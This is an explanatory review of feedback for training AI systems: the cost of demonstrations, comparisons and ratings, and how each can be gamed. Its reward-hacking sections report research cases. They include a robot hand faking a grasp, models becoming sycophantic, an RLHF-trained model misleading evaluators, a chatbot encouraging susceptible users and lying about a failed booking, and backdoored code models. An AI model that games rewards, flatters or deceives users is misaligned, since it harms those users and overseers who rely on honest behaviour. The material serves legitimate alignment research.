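Suppose engineers have $1,000 for feedback on short summaries and pay £9 (about $12) an hour, the rate paid to people labelling online comments in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026). Ignoring platform fees, $1,000 buys about 83 hours, or 300,000 seconds.

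| Feedback | Seconds per item | Items for $1,000 | Approximate information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written summary | 195.5 | 1,530 | 146,000 bits |
| Comparison of two summaries | 61.5 | 4,880 | At most 4,880 bits |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 40 | 7,500 | At most 17,400 bits |

The first figure in the last column is for a 41-token summary, the average length in the timing study, and assumes that the model gives each token a probability of 20% before training. Each token then conveys 2.3 bits, as much as a single five-point rating does if all five grades are equally likely and the rater makes no mistakes.

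Mistakes reduce these totals considerably. In the timing study, annotators agreed with the researchers 81% of the time. If the researchers were always right, each comparison conveyed about 0.3 bits, and $1,000 would buy about 1,460 bits.

The figure in the rating row is the least certain because its 40 seconds comes from a different task. Raters in that task saw three or four responses to the same prompt on one page, so they could read the prompt once for all of them.

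More bits don't necessarily make better training data. Many of the bits in a written summary record the writer's choice of words, which the engineers may not care about. A comparison contains far fewer bits, but they all concern which summary is better.

For a task like *WebGPT*'s, 83 hours of work at $12 an hour, or about $1,000, would buy about 330 demonstrations or 500 comparisons. One demonstration would therefore cost as much as about one and a half comparisons. If graduates charged more than $12 an hour, the same money would buy fewer of both.

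### Which data can a new model reuse?

A demonstration records what a person did, so it doesn't depend on which model the engineers had at the time. They can use a doctor's answer to the ibuprofen question to train this year's chatbot and reuse it for next year's.

Comparisons and ratings are judgments of particular outputs, usually from an old model. They stay true, but the new model may rarely produce similar outputs. Suppose the old chatbot often left out a warning about blood pressure. Raters' choices would train the reward model to favor answers that include it. If the new chatbot always gives the warning but sometimes gets the dose wrong, the old judgments are little help in telling which of its answers is better.

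Developers therefore collect new comparisons as the policy improves. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) repeatedly asked people to compare outputs from the current best policy. They also kept the older comparisons in the training data, so they evidently thought these still had some value.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* shows how much a mismatch between training and test data can matter. It compared a reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons from the researchers' own dataset with one trained on 90,000 comparisons from OpenAI's earlier summarisation project. The first model predicted people's choices in the researchers' dataset more accurately (73.4% against 68.6%), but the second was more accurate on OpenAI's test data (69.3% against 61.9%).

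This doesn't isolate the effect of age, because the two projects also used different raters. The two reward models were about equally accurate on a smaller set of 200 examples from the researchers' own dataset.

Demonstrations can also become outdated. They become less useful once a model can do better than the demonstrator, and a robot with different joints can't simply replay old commands. Corrections collected with DAgger are tailored to the mistakes of one particular policy.

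### Robots, operators and cameras

Robot demonstrations require machinery as well as labour. Bıyık notes in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that engineers usually collect hundreds of demonstrations to adapt a general-purpose robot model to each new task. Comparisons and ratings are easier to give, but a robot may need even more of them.

*HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) lists the resources used to build several large datasets. The table adds ABC-130K, which *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes as the largest open collection of teleoperated data.

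| Dataset | Hours | People, machines and tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DROID, teleoperated | 350 | 50 people over 12 months |
| AgiBot World, teleoperated | 2,976 | 100 robots, 217 tasks |
| ABC-130K, teleoperated | 3,553 | Two-armed robots, 195 tasks |
| Training data for π0, a private collection | Over 10,000 | Seven kinds of robot |
| Egocentric-100K, first-person video | 100,405 | 14,228 workers with cameras in their glasses |

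DROID and Egocentric-100K both average about seven recorded hours per person. Egocentric-100K, the video dataset, is nearly 300 times larger because nearly 300 times as many people contributed to it. Recruiting that many people is much easier when they don't need robots.

Ma and colleagues put the cost of a low-cost teleoperation station at about $20,000, and Allshire and colleagues put the robot used in AgiBot World at $30,000. *AoE* (2026), which presents a system for collecting video with a phone, estimates that teleoperation equipment costs over $50,000 per person. It gives $300 to $800 for a hand-held gripper with a camera, which a person uses to do the task directly. A mount for the person's own phone costs under $20 by the same paper's estimate.

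Demonstrating a task by hand, without the robot, is also faster than teleoperation. *RoboPaint* (2026) found that teleoperation took 2.57 times as long for simple pick-and-place, and up to 5.33 times as long for harder tasks such as clearing a table or folding clothes.

Filming a person takes less labor than teleoperating a robot, but this helps only if the robot can learn from the videos. A video shows a human hand and contains no motor commands. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) used AI to replace the person in each video with a robot and estimate the commands. They then trained policies on four pick-and-place tasks. Teleoperation took two people and produced 38 demonstrations per person-hour, while filming took one person and produced 214 videos.

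| Training data | Person-hours | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 teleoperated demonstrations | 5.3 | 47% |
| 200 human videos | 0.9 | 36% |
| 400 human videos | 1.9 | 52% |
| 200 of each | 6.2 | 71% |

A person-hour of filming helped training more than a person-hour of teleoperation, although a single teleoperated demonstration helped more than a single video. The best result came from adding less than an hour of filming to the teleoperated data.

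These person-hours leave out a lot of computing time and earlier labour. Converting a 15-second video took nearly 12 minutes on one high-end AI chip, so 400 videos of that length would take about 77 hours. The conversion models were also trained on 453 teleoperated recordings of the same robot, including demonstrations of the four test tasks. At 38 recordings per person-hour, those would have taken about 12 person-hours. Filming saves labour overall only if engineers reuse the conversion models for many tasks.

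Simulation can reduce human time further. With *Real2Sem2Real* (2026), a person spends about a minute filming one demonstration and scanning the scene, and a program then generates 2,000 simulated variations in about two and a half hours on one chip. By comparison, a person needed about two hours to teleoperate 150 demonstrations. But the simulated episodes all derive from one example, so none of them contains a different way of doing the task.

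Human video seems most useful for general training before a robot learns its own controls. Ma and colleagues trained one model on 5,000 hours of first-person video and another on 5,000 hours of robot data, then trained both on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations. On tasks outside those demonstrations, the model first trained on video predicted the robot's actions more accurately. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) found that 1,000 hours of video beat 5,000 hours of robot data in all three of its test settings, though in unfamiliar scenes the scores were close, at 48.2% and 45.6%.

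Generalist's *GEN-1* (2026) describes a commercial version of this approach. The company trained its model on half a million hours of data from devices that people wore while working, then used about one hour of robot data for each task. It reports an average success rate of 99% on its chosen tasks. Its previous model averaged 64%, and a version of that model without the general training averaged 19%. The new model also practised by trial and error, so its results aren't due to the recordings alone.

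Companies now pay large numbers of people to film themselves. The start-up Memories.ai says its contributors recorded over a million hours in one month (Shao, 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*).

Some of this footage is cheap because the people in it earn very little. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a woman who packs aprons in an Indian textile factory for $90 a month. Her employer had told her to wear a camera three times. She learned from NPR's reporter that the recordings were for training robots to do her job.

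### AI raters and automatic checks

The cheapest judgments for training language models now come from other models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the 2026 price of one human preference judgment at around $1 or more, sometimes over $10, and that of an AI judgment at less than one cent. Simple human labels can cost much less. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) estimates 10 to 70 cents per comparison, with each comparison taking between 10 seconds and five minutes.

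AI labelling is much cheaper than even low-cost human labelling. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, a study of hate-speech detection, 5,000 human labels cost $416, or 8.3 cents each. GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, about a tenth of a cent each.

But AI labels tend to have low noise and high bias, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains. Buying more labels averages out random mistakes, but it doesn't correct a mistake that the AI rater makes every time. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that adding 12 million unchecked comparisons barely improved its reward model, whereas carefully selected data did improve it. Human work accounted for only a few percent of the final data, but the paper credits it with most of the improvement.

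AI raters also let people write criteria instead of judging each answer. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, which introduced the term "reinforcement learning from AI feedback", people write general principles and an AI model uses them to judge answers. People can also write a rubric for a particular question. For the ibuprofen question, a doctor might award three points for mentioning blood pressure and two for suggesting a pharmacist, but give no points to any answer that calls the drug safe for everyone. An AI rater could then apply the rubric to thousands of answers, so the developer would pay for the doctor's time per question instead of per answer.

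Some tasks don't need a rater, because a program can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution or run tests on a piece of code. People still have to write the problems and tests, but checking each further attempt takes only computing time. Scoring a million training attempts by hand, at 40 seconds each, would take about 11,000 hours. Automatic checking works only where a test captures what people want, and such a test is easier to write for a sorting program than for a poem.

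Developers still buy human judgments in 2026, especially to check AI raters and evaluate finished models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* advises newcomers to try AI feedback first, but expects larger projects to add human data later. Robotics companies need people to film the work and to check the labels. Rick Zhuang of the chipmaker Nvidia told Shao that human review is essential when hands make subtle movements, objects are partly hidden or it is unclear where one action ends and the next begins.

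## How can each kind of feedback be gamed?

Training a policy against a reward model makes high-scoring behaviour more common, regardless of why it scores well. Comparisons and ratings are usually used to train such a model, so both are open to reward hacking. Behaviour cloning has no score to exploit, but it copies bad demonstrations as readily as good ones.

### A hand in front of a ball

In one of Christiano and colleagues' experiments, a simulated robot hand learned to fake a grasp by moving between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball (OpenAI, *Learning from human preferences*). The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth.

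The reward model had correctly learned that the raters preferred the fake grasps. More comparisons from the same camera angle would only have reinforced the raters' error. In other cases, the raters judge well but the reward model generalises badly. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. More varied comparisons could correct that kind of mistake.

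Picking the output with the highest score also tends to pick one whose score is too high. Suppose the score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with an average of zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that:

expected quality = score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and one that scores 6 has an expected quality of 3, so harder optimisation still helps. With errors of this kind, training raises quality by less than it raises the score. Quality falls only if the errors follow some other pattern, such as being much larger for unusual answers.

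### How far does quality rise before it falls?

Gao and colleagues found that quality does fall. Measuring this with people would have taken a huge number of judgments, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and tracked how the large model scored the results.

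The simplest method they tested is best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. As n grew, the true score rose, levelled off and then fell:

true gain = d × (a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of the average drift from the starting model, measured by the same logarithm as in the RLHF penalty. The constants a and b depend on the reward model. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, keeping the best of 10 answers raises true quality by 0.83, the best of 150 by 1.00, and the best of 10,000 by only 0.81. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

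Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Above that number, using more comparisons or a larger reward model improved the true score and reduced over-optimisation. The usual defence, penalising the model for drifting from its starting point, didn't improve the true score at any given amount of drift, so it did no better than stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

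More data helps, but with steeply diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The highest true gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that formula, a second improvement as large as the one from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take a total of about 1.2 billion. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well and implies 150 million.

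The pattern held when the researchers randomly changed about a third of the labels. They conclude that engineers should let drift grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model, have the same problem and follow the same law as reinforcement learning. In all three studies, an AI model stood in for the human judge, so they show how optimisation exploits a reward model's mistakes but not how it exploits people's.

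Christiano and colleagues guarded against gaming by continuing to collect comparisons during training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on new feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round brings a smaller gain. Engineers can also combine several reward models, so that a flawed answer earns a high reward only if most of them overrate it. *PIRA* (2025) describes this protection as partial.

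### Length and flattery

One of the oldest biases in reward models is towards longer responses, whatever their quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites studies showing this bias from the first uses of RLHF on language models to the present. Other biases favour overconfidence, agreement with the user, redundant white space and invented supporting details. According to the paper, leading reward models still have these biases.

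One defence is to subtract points for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that optimisation may then shift to another bias, so that answers become shorter but more overconfident. In the DPO study, a length correction didn't fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Models can learn to flatter from raters' preferences. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's comparison data that found people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs.

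Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can turn such a preference into a much stronger tendency in the model. Suppose a user wrongly believes that ibuprofen is safe to take with any other tablet, and the starting model agrees 30% of the time. If raters prefer the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model gives it a reward only 0.2 higher. Under the earlier formula for the best policy, the trained model agrees 54% of the time if the drift penalty's weight, λ, is 0.2, and 76% of the time if λ is 0.1.

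The effect is small when the starting model is already confident. If the model agreed only 1% of the time, the same training with λ at 0.1 would raise the rate to 7%. But strong optimisation can still favour agreement when correct answers earn a higher reward on average, because a few agreeing answers may have extremely high scores.

Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that agreeing responses often received higher rewards than other responses, and that the difference predicted which way behaviour would shift. They propose a penalty just large enough to stop training from making the policy agree with false beliefs more often than the starting model did. Applying it requires a reliable way to detect agreement.

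Repairing a finished reward model has had mixed results. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. The repair removed an internal pattern that separates agreement from disagreement. On one set of questions, an 8-billion-parameter model abandoned a correct judgment for the user's suggestion 36.5% of the time before the repair and 16.0% after it. For another model on maths problems, the rate rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

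### Do scores resist distraction?

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues tested whether comparisons are easier to game than scores. The raters were all AI models, two Llama and two Qwen. Each first judged pairs of chatbot answers. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions not to change the facts.

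The rewriting reversed about 35% of verdicts when the raters compared the answers, but only 9% when they scored each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 7. The three styles were about equally effective.

Scores could have changed less because they are robust or because they are insensitive. A useless rater that gave every answer a 7 would never reverse a verdict. The researchers also tested pairs of answers that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well. Scores tied for 85% to 93% of these pairs, while comparisons tied for only 2% to 7%. Ties were the right result here, but a rater that gave every answer a 7 would also have produced them, so this test doesn't rule out insensitivity.

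Another test included answers that broke one, two or three of the instructions. Comparisons and scores could both identify the better answer when the worse one had no added distraction, especially if it broke several instructions. When the worse answer sounded more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, but scores changed little.

But a rater can check formatting instructions one answer at a time. For open-ended answers, the study doesn't measure how often a real improvement would have changed the scores. Yagubyan's results suggest that coarse scores can miss differences between two good answers. The figures also don't show how people would respond to the same rewriting.

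The result seems to conflict with *MENLO*, in which AI raters judged more accurately when they saw two answers together. The results may differ because nobody had rewritten *MENLO*'s answers to attract the rater. Seeing both answers makes small differences easier to notice, including ones that don't matter.

This weakness also affects rankings of chatbots. When Tripathi and colleagues made answers from the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose sharply in a ranking based on AI comparisons. A ranking based on scores changed less.

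Rankings based on people's votes also give developers a reason to tune for style. LMArena is a public ranking built from users' pairwise votes. In April 2025, Meta advertised the high position of a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation. The version Meta released ranked far lower. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

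### Convincing people of wrong answers

If a policy exploits only the reward model's mistakes, its output should look bad to a person. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training could also teach a policy to fool people. They used programming problems and questions about long passages, all with known answers. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. All earned more for correct judgments.

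People approved the models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, but the outputs were barely more accurate. The table shows how often people approved incorrect outputs.

| Task and source of the training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on public chatbot votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
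| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and supported them with more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on those from the untrained model, so their extra mistakes don't seem to be due to carelessness.

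A later check of the code casts doubt on how far these results apply to normal training. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll describe the check in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training program had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions became impossible to answer. The reward model hadn't seen the passages at all, so the policy could learn to sound right without being able to learn to answer correctly.

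A repeat of the public-votes experiment used complete passages and a newer model, which was prompted to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, with no sign of reward hacking. Another test kept the new model and prompt but again cut the passages short and hid them from the reward model. The policy learned little, but it didn't show the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy. The new model, the prompt or both may therefore explain part of the difference from the original result.

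The ICLR Blogposts article covered only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the study with human raters. The programming experiment had a milder version of the issue, with about 30% of the problem descriptions cut short. Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real raters don't have time to check long sources.

That is a fair description of some rating work, but it doesn't justify hiding the passage from the policy. The original experiment is best read as evidence of what can happen when training rewards persuasion and the policy can't get a higher reward by being right. It gives a poor estimate of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. Giving the policy and the judge the evidence they need is one defence that follows from the replication.

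### Training on users' reactions

Unlike paid raters, who follow instructions, users click a thumbs-up for their own reasons. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the clicks.

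Some expert testers had said the updated model felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured flattery. OpenAI released the update partly because users in a small trial liked it. The trial was a poor safeguard because it measured users' approval, which training had just rewarded.

OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, then restored the previous version. It added flattery tests to its release process and said it would block future releases over behaviour problems, even if user trials looked good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It gave no figures for how well these measures worked.

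*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements from a similar case at Meta. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the company's chatbot would react to a message with a heart, which happens to about one message in 1,000. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the number of hearts users gave. The researchers then trained three policies with different weights on this reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested them on real users.

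| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The policy with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in every message, even when the user had typed gibberish. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model could therefore score goodbyes highly as if they made conversations go well, when they were only a sign that a conversation had gone well. A comparison would have helped somewhat, because both answers would have followed the same conversation.

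The simplest defence was to lower the weight. At a weight of 0.1, the researchers saw no repeated goodbyes, but they lost about two-thirds of the increase in hearts. They suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, though they didn't test this.

The increase was small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. The result for the lower weight is also less certain than it appears, because the significance test treated messages from the same user as independent. Still, this is rare evidence from live users, and it shows that reward hacking occurred even though the reward model had predicted their reactions well.

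### Targeting the users who can be manipulated

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows why clicks rewarding harmful answers may matter even when they come from only a few users. The researchers repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot with KTO on positive and negative ratings from simulated users.

In one setting, users asked for help with problems such as drug use, and some gave positive ratings to answers that encouraged the behavior. The chatbot learned to encourage these users even when they made up only 2% of the total, while it continued to treat the others properly. This gained reward from the susceptible users without losing reward from the other 98%, as encouraging everyone would have done.

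This works only if something in the conversation distinguishes the two groups. In the main experiment, the susceptible users' descriptions implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The researchers report that other distinguishing details also worked. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can't target individual raters in the same way.

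In another setting, a booking tool failed but the user couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, because users gave worse ratings when it admitted the problem.

As one defence, Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into the training data. This did little to reduce the chatbot's encouragement of harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the mix. It did improve the chatbot's results on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, which could have given developers false confidence. Those tests often missed the problem anyway. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored about the same on the tests as before training.

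The other defence used a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and switched to another form of deception, trying to talk users out of travelling.

Because the users were simulated and the researchers chose the settings, this result shows what can happen but not how often it does. The risk also comes mainly from who gives the feedback, since users choosing between two answers could reward flattery or a hidden lie just as well as users clicking a thumbs-up.

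### What copying gets wrong

Behaviour cloning compares the policy's actions with the demonstrator's, so a policy can't improve its result by looking successful to a human evaluator. Hiding the ball from the camera would not have improved the result of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp it, unless a demonstrator had done the same.

A policy trained to copy demonstrations learns from failed ones as well as successful ones, unless labels like those of Ai and colleagues show which ones failed.

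A policy can also learn the right action from the wrong cue. Suppose a light on a car's dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. If the light is visible in the recordings, a cloned policy can predict most of the driver's braking from it, without learning to detect pedestrians. Its loss on the recordings will be low, but on the road the light stays off until the car brakes, so the policy may never start braking. Hiding the light removes that cue. DAgger can also help, because the driver provides the correct action for situations where the policy failed to brake.

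Someone can also plant bad examples on purpose. Wen and colleagues describe a language model that other researchers had trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. This is called a backdoor, and tests will miss it if they never include the trigger.

Wen and colleagues cite a detector that uses a model's internal activity to identify backdoors, which are deliberately planted behaviours. It scored 99.3% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. When they tested this approach on their own model, which had learned during training to produce convincing but faulty programs, it did little better than guessing. Success on planted examples therefore doesn't show that a detector will detect reward hacking.

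When engineers infer a reward from demonstrations, the system trained on it again has a score to exploit. In the earlier delivery example, the inferred reward penalised the robot for each step on the rug but included nothing about other objects in the room. If the demonstrator had always walked around a vase, a robot optimising that reward could still knock it over to save a step. A robot that cloned the demonstrator's route would have avoided the vase, at least while the room stayed the same.

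A policy trained to copy examples can also learn to game a score if engineers use that score to choose the examples. Han and colleagues' training program generated four answers at a time and trained the policy on the one that the reward model scored highest. The policy still learned to say goodbye too often.

### When people manipulate the feedback

In the cases of reward hacking above, people gave honest feedback, and training exploited their mistakes or the reward model's. Raters can also mislead a system on purpose. The reward model may predict these misleading answers perfectly, so a larger reward model or a limit on drift won't solve the problem.

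Suppose 10% of raters always favour a dangerous answer over a safe one. If honest raters choose the safe answer 99% of the time, it wins 89% of comparisons overall. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap in reward shrinks from 4.6 to 2.1, but the safe answer still scores higher. With ratings, suppose honest raters give the safe answer a 9 and the dangerous one a 3, while the manipulators give them 1 and 10. The averages become 8.2 and 3.7, so the safe answer again scores higher. Manipulation is more likely to change the result when honest raters are closely divided. If they prefer one answer only 55% of the time, the same 10% can reduce its share to 49.5% and reverse the result.

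The fixed scale limits what each manipulator can do. Willingness-to-pay questions have no such limit unless engineers cap or standardise the amounts.

Planted demonstrations can have a more concentrated effect. If 10% of demonstrators give a dangerous answer whatever the prompt, a policy that copies them all will give it about 10% of the time. But if they give it only when the prompt contains a rare phrase that no honest demonstrator has seen, the policy can learn to give it almost every time the phrase appears. Williams and colleagues warn that a user's ratings could create a similar backdoor in a personalised chatbot by training it to misbehave only with people who share that user's profile.

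Feedback can distort training even without a coordinated attack. Han and colleagues found that users seldom gave hearts to refusals, even when the chatbot was right to refuse, so the reward model learned to penalise them. Filtering the data with a safety classifier helped only slightly, so the researchers relied instead on a separate safety reward based on expert judgments. The safety score still fell somewhat when they added the reward for hearts.

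Questions with known answers can identify raters who click at random. They are less effective against someone who answers honestly on most topics and lies about one. To find that person, engineers need several independent judgments of the same outputs, and even then they may struggle to tell a lie from a sincere minority view.

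## What happens when the three are tested side by side or combined?

No single kind of feedback has come first in every direct test. Combining kinds often helps, though part of the gain comes from having more feedback. The two broadest tests covered all three of demonstrations, comparisons and ratings but used simulated feedback, while the tests with people covered two kinds at a time.

### Ten tasks with simulated feedback

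Metz and colleagues tried six kinds of feedback on ten simulated tasks: six with walking, running or swimming robots, one with a robot arm and three with driving scenes. Programs that had already learned each task from its true reward supplied the demonstrations, and the researchers calculated the ratings and comparisons from the same reward, so no people took part.

The researchers collected 10,000 items of each kind of feedback, mostly about clips of up to 50 steps. To produce ratings, they divided the range of clip rewards into ten equal bands. To produce comparisons, they recorded which of two clips had the higher reward, leaving out near ties. The demonstration-based reward model learned to score the expert program's behaviour above random behaviour. The researchers then trained policies on each reward model and repeated the process with five datasets.

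Other kinds of feedback matched comparisons on most tasks and sometimes beat them. Demonstrations gave the best results for the swimming robot. The strongest kind overall was a reward value attached to a whole group of similar situations and actions. Engineers seldom use this kind, and it would be hard to collect from people. On three tasks, some of the policies trained on feedback did as well as the expert programs. For the swimming robot and a four-legged one, the policies trained on feedback did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

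The demonstration-based reward models trained good policies even though their correlation with the true reward was fairly low. With a simulated humanoid, for example, the policies came close to the expert. With the four-legged robot, however, the correlation was high but the policies were poor.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose standing, walking and running have true rewards of 0, 8 and 10. A reward model that scores them 0, 9 and 8 has a correlation of 0.96 with the true rewards, but a robot trained to maximise its score will walk. A model that scores them 5, 0 and 6 has a slightly negative correlation, but a robot trained on it will run. The robot's choice depends only on which behaviour scores highest, which correlation mostly doesn't measure. If the robot became unable to run, however, the second model would lead it to stand rather than walk.

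Metz and colleagues also added noise to the feedback. As the noise grew, correlation with the true reward fell more for reward models trained on ratings and comparisons than for those trained on demonstrations, whose correlation was lower to begin with. The policies often still performed surprisingly well, and a moderate amount of noise sometimes improved them.

These noise results are hard to apply to people. The simulated noise mostly reversed comparisons between clips of similar quality, whereas a person who misclicks can get an easy pair wrong. For demonstrations, the researchers altered the positions and actions after they were recorded. A real slip changes what the demonstrator does next, so the test probably understates the harm from clumsy demonstrations.

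With fewer items, comparisons still worked relatively well, but ratings got noticeably worse. The researchers treat this as a rough indication because they had set the rating bands using the full dataset. The main test also favoured demonstrations by giving every kind of feedback the same number of items. Ten thousand clips of expert behaviour contain up to 500,000 recorded actions and would take a person far longer to produce than 10,000 comparisons.

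### One demonstration or 64 comparisons

In *MAVRL*, Baur and colleagues tested comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stop signals, which mark when a supervisor would have halted the system. The teachers were again simulated. Three of the tasks take place on small grids with a goal and, in some cases, dangerous squares. The other three are swinging up a two-part pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. In the table, a policy trained on the true reward scores 100 and random actions score 0. The last column combines all four kinds of feedback.

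| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a sparse reward | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 95.3 |
| Pendulum | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 97.9 |
| Pole on a cart | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Spacecraft | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 93.5 |

Demonstrations did best of the three on four tasks, comparisons on one and ratings on one. The combination averaged about 98, compared with 89 for demonstrations, 72 for comparisons and 69 for ratings. It was also much more dependable than any single kind, with a lowest score of 93.5. But on the spacecraft task, adding the other kinds of feedback to the demonstrations lowered the score by 22 points.

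These figures don't show which kind of feedback takes the least time to give, because the researchers chose how many items of each to supply. On the grids, they used one demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stop signals, so a single demonstration beat 64 comparisons on two grids out of three. For the spacecraft, they used 32 demonstrations and 256 items of every other kind. If demonstrating a landing takes ten times as long as comparing a pair of clips, the 32 demonstrations took more time than the 256 comparisons.

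The grid with the trap is an exception. The demonstration left little uncertainty about the squares on the expert's route but a lot about most others. An expert who avoids a trap doesn't show how bad it is. Comparisons between random routes were more likely to include one that went wrong.

The combination also had far more feedback than any single kind, with 385 items on each grid. To check whether this explained its success, Baur and colleagues ran a second test that gave every method the same total of 64 items, or 256 for the spacecraft. They used a search program to divide the total between kinds of feedback and tune the training settings.

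Most of the advantage disappeared. Averaged over the six tasks, the combination of all four scored 79, demonstrations 78, comparisons 75 and ratings 74. On the pendulum and the pole, almost everything scored close to 100. On the grid with the trap, the full combination scored 46.3, while comparisons alone scored 74.5. Some pairs did better than the full combination. For example, demonstrations with ratings scored 99.1 on the cliff grid, where demonstrations alone scored 45.4 and ratings alone 61.6.

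The grid results also vary a lot by chance. Demonstrations alone scored 45.4 on the cliff grid in this test and 80.4 in the first test, even though the first used only one. The search also capped the number of demonstrations (at 16 on the grids, for example), so a mixture's low score may partly reflect how the search divided the total.

Together, the two tests support adding a second or third kind of feedback when it is cheap to collect. They give much weaker support for splitting a small, fixed number of items four ways.

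Baur and colleagues also found that mixing kinds of feedback can make a learned reward hold up better when the task changes. They changed some tasks after learning the reward, for instance by making the robot's movements on a grid more random, and then trained new policies on the old reward. On the grids, rewards learned from all four kinds of feedback lost less of their value than rewards learned from one. On the altered spacecraft task, rewards learned from the mixture and from demonstrations alone both held up much better than behaviour cloning.

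### The same answers, scored and compared by people

*HelpSteer2-Preference*, by Wang and colleagues, comes closest to a fair test of ratings against comparisons for chatbots. Each rater saw a prompt and two responses, scored each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities, and then said which was better and by how much. Raters could reject both responses as invalid but couldn't call them equal.

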